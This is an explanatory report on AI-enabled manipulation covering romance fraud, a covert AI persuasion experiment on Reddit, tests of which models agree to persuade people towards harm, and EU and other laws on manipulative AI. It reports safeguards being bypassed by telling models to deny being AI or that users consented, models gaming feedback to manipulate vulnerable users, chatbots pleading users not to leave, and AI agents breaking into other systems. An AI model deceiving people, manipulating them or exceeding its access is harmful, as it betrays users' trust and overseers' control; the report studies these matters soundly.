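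Some volunteers briefly suspected that the agent was not human, usually because it knew so much. The researchers had told it to deny being an AI, and this one-sentence instruction overrode the safeguards of the models they used. They also ran romance-baiting conversations through three commercial filters for harmful content, which flagged none of them. Each message in such a conversation looks like ordinary kindness, so a filter that checks only the text finds nothing harmful.

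### What the loss figures include

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded about 17,900 complaints of romance and confidence fraud in 2024, with losses of $672 million, or about $37,500 per complaint. The category includes frauds committed without AI, so these figures don't measure how much money people lost because of AI.

They also leave out many losses. Some victims never report the fraud because they are ashamed or still believe in the relationship. When a false lover persuades someone to put money into a fake trading site, the loss may be counted as investment fraud, for which the FBI recorded losses of more than $6.5 billion that year. Gressel and colleagues cite a far larger estimate, of more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passing through accounts linked to these frauds over four years.

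These totals can't show whether AI makes fraudsters more likely to succeed with each person they approach. Showing that would require comparing similar fraudsters with and without AI, or at least knowing how many people each one approached and how many paid. If AI lets one worker write to twice as many people and the same share of them pay, losses double even though no one has become easier to manipulate.

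### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers have also used AI to persuade people covertly. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some of the team's accounts claimed an identity that would give them authority on the subject, such as being a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules required users to disclose AI-written comments, and its members did not know they were part of an experiment.

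The team compared personalised AI comments, generic AI comments, and comments by a model trained to imitate the forum's successful users. To personalise comments, the team used a second model to guess each poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. People on this forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. According to the team's draft, personalised comments earned a delta about 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent, and imitative ones 9 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for human users.

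The gap between AI and human comments is less informative than it looks because the researchers did not randomly assign people to receive a human reply, and many human comments on a thread are short, late or poorly argued. A delta also records only what someone said in public that day, which may differ from what they believed a month later. The comparison between personalised and generic comments is sounder, and again suggests that knowing about the reader adds little.

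According to the draft, nobody on the forum had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Their silence is weak evidence that nobody noticed, but the setting was more realistic than a laboratory, where participants expect to be studied.

The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025, after the team contacted them. The researchers argued that they had reviewed each comment for harm and that the topic was important enough to justify the deception. The moderators replied that people had come to the forum to talk to other people and had not agreed to be test subjects. The researchers had falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The small academic team had spent months on a public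 website doing most of what GoLaxy described.

### Which models agree to persuade people towards harm

Developers can make misuse harder by training their models to refuse harmful requests. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tests whether models will try to persuade users of claims on topics ranging from whether cake is better than pie to terrorist recruitment. The test matters because many models that refused to help with a crime directly agreed to persuade someone else to commit it.

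In February 2026 Kowal and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied with requests on plainly harmful topics such as violence and human trafficking, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost always did. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had complied 35 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed a sentence calling the exercise a research study and another urging the model to try hard, Gemini 3 Pro still complied in 75 per cent of cases.

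It also complied more often when it reasoned less before replying, about 90 per cent of the time on the low setting and 25 per cent on the high one. The other two models stayed near zero on both. Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash complied less often than Gemini 3 Pro. These models are no longer the newest, and because rates had risen and fallen from one Gemini release to the next, later versions may not behave like earlier ones.

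The test measures only willingness, because nobody could ethically try to recruit real people to terrorism to see whether the arguments work. But Kowal and colleagues point out that in Google's own tests, the odds of changing someone's belief roughly doubled on average between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. They think a real increase in persuasive ability is the most likely explanation, although the change was not statistically significant.

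Refusals on extreme topics also do not prevent most of the misuse in these cases. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20 per cent of the time on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control of AI. A romance fraudster asks for a warm reply to a lonely person, and a propagandist asks for a comment about electricity prices. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to everyone else, so developers have to look for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

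### How the misusers compare

The table compares four groups by what they want, how they reach people, what they know about those people, and how quickly they learn whether an attempt worked.

| Who | Motive | Access to people | Data | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Political advantage, silencing critics | Strong over media at home; fake accounts and planted stories abroad | Surveillance records, collected posts and profiles | Views and replies, plus staff reports that may be inflated |
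| Political contractors | Fees from clients | Adverts they buy and accounts they create | Voter files, consumer data, clients' lists | Clicks and polls, but rarely a measured effect on votes |
| Criminals | Money | Calls and private messages | Public profiles and whatever victims tell them | Payment, often within days or weeks |
| Companies | Sales, or time spent on a product | Their own apps and devices | Detailed records of each user's behaviour | Continuous, often from controlled experiments |

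Contractors are in the weakest position. They must pay for access to people, and a client who wins an election cannot tell whether the contractor helped. Contractors therefore have more reason to improve their sales pitches than their methods, and Cambridge Analytica's record fits that pattern. States have more money and can keep trying for years, but abroad they also struggle to get noticed and to know what worked.

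Criminals have much less data than a state or a large company, but they talk to each target privately and can see clearly whether an approach worked. They can drop a target who hesitates and copy the script of a colleague who gets paid. Their success depends on a false identity and a good story, neither of which requires reading emotions from a face or hiding anything in an image. They do use AI to alter what targets see and hear. Gressel and colleagues found that face-swapping during brief video calls had become routine. The face-swapping is meant to make the false identity believable.

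Secretly altering a real caller's smile or reordering a feed requires control of the channel. The companies that run calling apps, social networks and companion chatbots have that control, and they could test an alteration on more people than any researcher could recruit. A state could gain the same access by ordering a domestic company to cooperate or by breaking into its systems. Neither The New York Times nor Ohlberg reports that GoLaxy had such access to Western platforms.

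Some researchers fear that misusers will eventually combine all of these methods. Emotional AI Lab's *AI Propaganda Isn't Just a Content Problem. It's an Emotional Infrastructure Problem* describes two scenarios by Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay, set in an imaginary country with weak data protection. In them, malicious actors use social media profiles, then bodily signals and finally brain sensors to find people's deepest anxieties and exploit them around elections. No investigator has documented such an operation. For now, fraudsters can usually make a victim feel afraid or loved with a phone call or a few weeks of attentive messages.

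## The European Union's ban on subliminal and manipulative AI

Fraud was a crime before AI, but it is less clear which laws stop a company from secretly enhancing callers' smiles or selling a chatbot that begs users not to leave. The European Union (EU) addressed this kind of influence in its 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive legal framework for AI anywhere, according to the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*. Article 5 of the Act bans a short list of practices outright, starting with manipulation.

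### The conditions for a breach

Article 5(1)(a) applies both to companies that put an AI system on the EU market and to organisations that use one. A system breaks the ban only if it meets every one of these conditions:

- Technique: it works subliminally, "beyond a person's consciousness", or is purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- Distorted behaviour: the technique aims to change someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
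- Impaired decision: it does so by appreciably weakening the person's ability to make an informed decision, and they choose something they would not have chosen otherwise.
- Significant harm: the result seriously harms that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how to apply these terms. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but authorities and courts are likely to find the guidelines persuasive, according to *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss.

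Under the guidelines, a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if no human intended it. A system may learn manipulation from its training data or by gaming human feedback, as Williams and Carroll's models did with simulated users. But if the manipulation is incidental, a company that has taken suitable precautions is not in breach. Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to commit fraud. A chatbot's ordinary factual errors may not count as deceptive if its maker has warned users and built in safeguards.

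The change in behaviour has to be substantial. An authority would normally consider how the technique affects an average member of the target group, but it can consider one particular person if the system tailors its messages. It does not have to wait until someone's behaviour changes, because the system only has to be capable of distorting behaviour in this way.

Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The European Commission says the relevant factors include severity, duration, the number of people affected and their vulnerability, but the effect on each individual must still be significant. This seems to exclude influence that is tiny for each person and large only in total, as in Facebook's 2012 experiment.

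### From the 2021 draft to the final text

The Commission proposed the ban in April 2021, and the European Parliament rewrote it in June 2023 before negotiating the final text with national governments. *Regulating AI*, by Zhong, O’Neill and Hoffmann, quotes the first two versions in full.

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Same as Parliament's |
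| Intent | Required | Not required if the effect is there | Not required if the effect is there |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant, of any kind | Significant, of any kind |
| Vulnerable groups | Age, physical or mental disability | Also personality traits and social or economic situation | Age, disability, specific social or economic situation |

The revisions widened the ban to cover techniques that people can perceive, effects nobody intended and financial loss. They also narrowed it by requiring that physical or psychological harm be significant and that people's decisions be impaired, neither of which the 2021 draft required. The final text also dropped the Parliament's reference to known or predicted personality traits, which might have protected people whom software had identified as unusually anxious or impulsive.

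### What "subliminal" means in law

The Act does not define "subliminal". The European Commission uses the word more broadly than psychologists do, and applies it where people are unaware of an influence, of how it works or of its effects on their decisions. Read literally, this covers all three ways of going unnoticed: subliminal stimuli, unnoticed alterations and unrecognised influence. The guidelines give these examples:

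- words or pictures that flash by too quickly in a video
- sounds that are too quiet to notice, or that other sounds mask
- faint physical sensations
- images hidden inside other images
- misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people miss another
- changes to someone's sense of time that make them impatient or dependent

Misdirection does not fit the psychological definition of subliminal influence, because everything is in plain view. In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Tegan Cohen (2023) gives the example of a budget airline booking page that preselects a paid seat and mentions the free option in small print. She also doubts that hidden images fit the definition. A KFC television advert once showed a dollar bill in the lettuce of a chicken burger, and she suggests that viewers could see it but did not pay attention to it.

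The guidelines also describe a game that uses a headset to read players' brain activity and secretly trains them to reveal information such as their bank details.

Using a subliminal technique does not in itself break the law. The European Commission would permit a chatbot that uses such techniques to help people stop smoking, because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. It would also permit a language-learning app that uses them openly and with the user's consent. An older EU rule is stricter about advertising. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that the Audiovisual Media Services Directive forbids subliminal techniques in commercial communications. Cohen points out that this rule applies whether or not the technique works or harms anyone.

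### Vulnerable people, and emotions at work

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. The system must still distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. However, the influence need not be hidden, and an authority need not show that it impaired an informed decision. The guidelines' examples include a toy that rewards a child for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects, and software that aims adverts for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes.

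Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this provision, since anyone can be lonely. According to the guidelines, Article 5(1)(a) may cover a company that exploits loneliness if its technique meets all the conditions there.

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even without evidence of manipulation or harm, and it also protects job applicants. According to the European Commission, it covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing, not from the content of a written message. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but may not use software to infer that they are happy. The Act's preamble cites serious concerns about the science behind such systems, and the weak link between facial expressions and feelings supports those concerns.

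Customers have much less protection. A call centre may use software to detect anger in callers' voices, but not in its employees'. Glasses that read a wearer's reactions in a café would also fall outside Article 5(1)(f). The guidelines describe an advertiser that secretly infers people's emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. They classify this as manipulation, but it breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

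Emotion recognition outside work and education counts as "high-risk" under the Act, so it must meet extra safety requirements. A 2026 amendment postponed those requirements by 16 months, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

### Dates, fines and enforcement

These bans applied from 2 February 2025, two days before the Commission issued its guidelines, and the penalties from 2 August. According to Pingen (2025), national market surveillance authorities enforce the bans and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of annual worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher of the two figures for most companies, but *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that it is the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €700 million, while a start-up that takes in €10 million from a companion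 app could face at most €700,000.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act but left its manipulation ban in place. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and these bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Because the new bans depend on what a system produces, nobody has to prove that a particular image changed a decision or caused significant harm, the hardest things to prove under the manipulation ban. A provider is in breach if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of using its system and its safeguards are inadequate.

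It is unclear whether any national authority has opened a case under the manipulation ban. The enforcement that has drawn the most attention concerns hacking. In October 2026, the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) and the original report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Italy fined Replika's maker €5 million under data-protection law rather than the manipulation ban, according to Mills' *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (2026).

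### A raised smile and a pleading companion

Two products show how demanding the ban's conditions are. One is a calling app that secretly makes both people appear to smile more, as the software in the speed-dating experiment did. The other is a companion chatbot that pleads with users when they say goodbye.

| Condition | Smile-raising app | Pleading companion |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably met, because callers do not know about the alteration | Arguable, because the plea is open but may still be manipulative |
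| Distorted behaviour | Uncertain, because experiments measured ratings | Weak for one goodbye, stronger for months of heavy use |
| Impaired decision | Arguable, because callers lack a relevant fact | Uncertain, because users can recognise a plea and close the app |
| Significant harm | Unlikely in dating, possible in selling investments | Unlikely for an extra minute, possible for lasting dependence |

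The calling app would most clearly fail to meet the ban's condition on harm. Agreeing to see someone again is not a serious harm, even if software made the call more pleasant. The condition could be met if a firm used the same filter to sell risky investments, because customers might lose their savings. An authority would then need evidence that a raised smile makes people more likely to invest, and no experiment has tested this. A visible notice about the filter would help the firm's defence, since the European Commission considers that labels on altered content reduce the risk of deception.

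The companion is a closer case. Users can see its pleas, but the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist. However, a single delay as short as those De Freitas and colleagues measured is not the significant harm the ban requires.

Months of pleading by a companion app might be different, because the guidelines accept that psychological harm can build up gradually. In their examples, a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and risks suicidal behaviour could cause significant harm, while one that merely uses human-like emotion to be more engaging, without creating unhealthy attachment, is unlikely to. An authority would have to decide where the pleading app falls between these two examples.

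Its task would be easier if the user were a child. It could use Article 5(1)(b), which does not require an impaired decision, and the guidelines say that a risk acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children.

### Objections to the ban

The harm threshold is difficult to meet with statistics. Suppose 5 per cent of people like a companion app's users would become seriously depressed in a given year, and that the app raises this to 5.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need roughly

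16 × 0.0525 × 0.9475 / 0.005² ≈ 32,000

people with the app and as many without it, far more than took part in the trial by OpenAI and MIT. Even with a large enough trial, nobody could tell which users the app had harmed. Of every 55 who became depressed, 50 would have done so anyway, so the chance that the app was responsible in any one case would be about one in eleven. The words "reasonably likely" help, because an authority can act on the risk without finding a victim. But it still needs a plausible causal link, and the guidelines exclude harm from outside causes that the company could not reasonably have foreseen.

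Hidden influence also leaves little evidence. Cohen points out that a subliminal stimulus comes to light only if the manipulator reveals it or someone detects it, and that it arguably stops being subliminal once detected. The guidelines' broad definition reduces this legal problem, but the influence is still hard to detect. To detect the calling app's manipulation, two callers would have to record the video each of them sent and compare it with what the other received. The companion's pleas are easier to document because they remain in the chat history.

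Tailored messages also make manipulation harder to recognize. Many shoppers know why prices end in 99 cents because everyone sees the same prices and journalists have written about the practice. If software shows each person a different message, people have no common message to compare.

Cohen's main criticism of the 2021 draft was that it focused on the wrong danger. In her view, manipulative AI is powerful because it can find and exploit weaknesses in how a particular person makes decisions. A machine-learning system can build a detailed profile of someone, then repeatedly try an approach and learn from the response, without the person seeing any of this. The draft banned subliminal stimuli and protected a few groups, but those groups did not include, for example, healthy adults who habitually gamble late at night.

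The evidence supports her on subliminal stimuli. Zhong and colleagues found no concrete evidence that AI systems had used subliminal techniques to manipulate people, and noted that some researchers wanted to remove the term from the law. The evidence that exploiting individual weaknesses makes manipulation more effective is mixed. Williams and Carroll's models learned to single out vulnerable simulated users, but tailoring political messages to real people has made them little more persuasive.

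The final law partly answers her objection. It bans purposefully manipulative techniques, and the guidelines specifically mention messages that exploit an individual's vulnerabilities. But the ban still applies only when these lead to significant harm, so a system could exploit the gambler's habit for small sums without clearly breaking it.

Dropping the harm condition would close that gap, but supporters of a narrow ban can argue that it would prohibit ordinary advertising too. Advertisers routinely appeal to emotion and choose flattering pictures, and few customers could say how an advert affected them. The guidelines also describe lawful persuasion in demanding terms, which include explaining what the AI system is for and how it works. Without the harm condition, many harmless adverts might be hard to defend. The Act's preamble therefore states that common and legitimate commercial practices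 such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

Consumer law already forbids misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm, and advertising has continued. This weakens the argument that a broader AI ban would threaten advertising. Such a ban could use the same tests as consumer law, though they were written for dealings between traders and customers and might not suit a political chatbot.

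### What other laws cover

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Even accurate information can break the directive if it is presented in a misleading way. The Commission's 2021 guidance counts continuing to use a service, for instance by scrolling through a feed, as such a decision. A companion chatbot that pleads with users to stay is therefore more likely to break consumer law than Article 5. The directive protects only consumers, so it does not help people manipulated by a propagandist or an employer.

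United States federal law also forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, which resembles the European harm threshold. A deceptive practice need only be likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice.

The EU's Digital Services Act bans interface designs on online platforms that deceive or manipulate users, again without requiring significant harm. It also places extra duties on the largest services. In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot on the EU's list of services under closer scrutiny, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

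California and New York impose specific duties on operators of companion chatbots, which are easier to check than manipulation. California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must say that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation without waiting for a regulator to act.

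New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion apps to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and direct users to help. The apps must also remind users of all ages, at the start and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general enforces the law. The European manipulation ban contains none of these routine duties, but neither state law directly forbids a chatbot from pleading with an adult who wants to leave.

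In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. Under the draft, an emotional companion must offer an easy way to exit and stop promptly when a user asks to leave, whether by pressing a button or typing certain words. Providers may not design services with the goal of making users dependent or replacing human company, and they must prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use. The draft also forbids "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions. Regulators often revise such drafts, so the final terms may differ.

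An authority could test the exit rule by saying goodbye to an app a few hundred times, much as De Freitas and colleagues did. It would not need to measure anyone's distress. Other parts of the draft are more intrusive because they require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, which means monitoring private conversations more closely.

In September 2026 the European Commission proposed rules for chatbots that children can use, as part of the EU KIDS Act. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a child had told it in earlier conversations, unless safety required it. The proposal covers general assistants as well as dedicated companions, and it regulates the design of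 the relationship whether or not a harmful decision has followed.

Roeingh doubts that providers can tell in advance when attachment will become dependency, particularly because the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. He considers a chatbot that acts upset when a child leaves to be one such unclear case. The proposal also does not expressly address model training, which can itself make a chatbot clingy.
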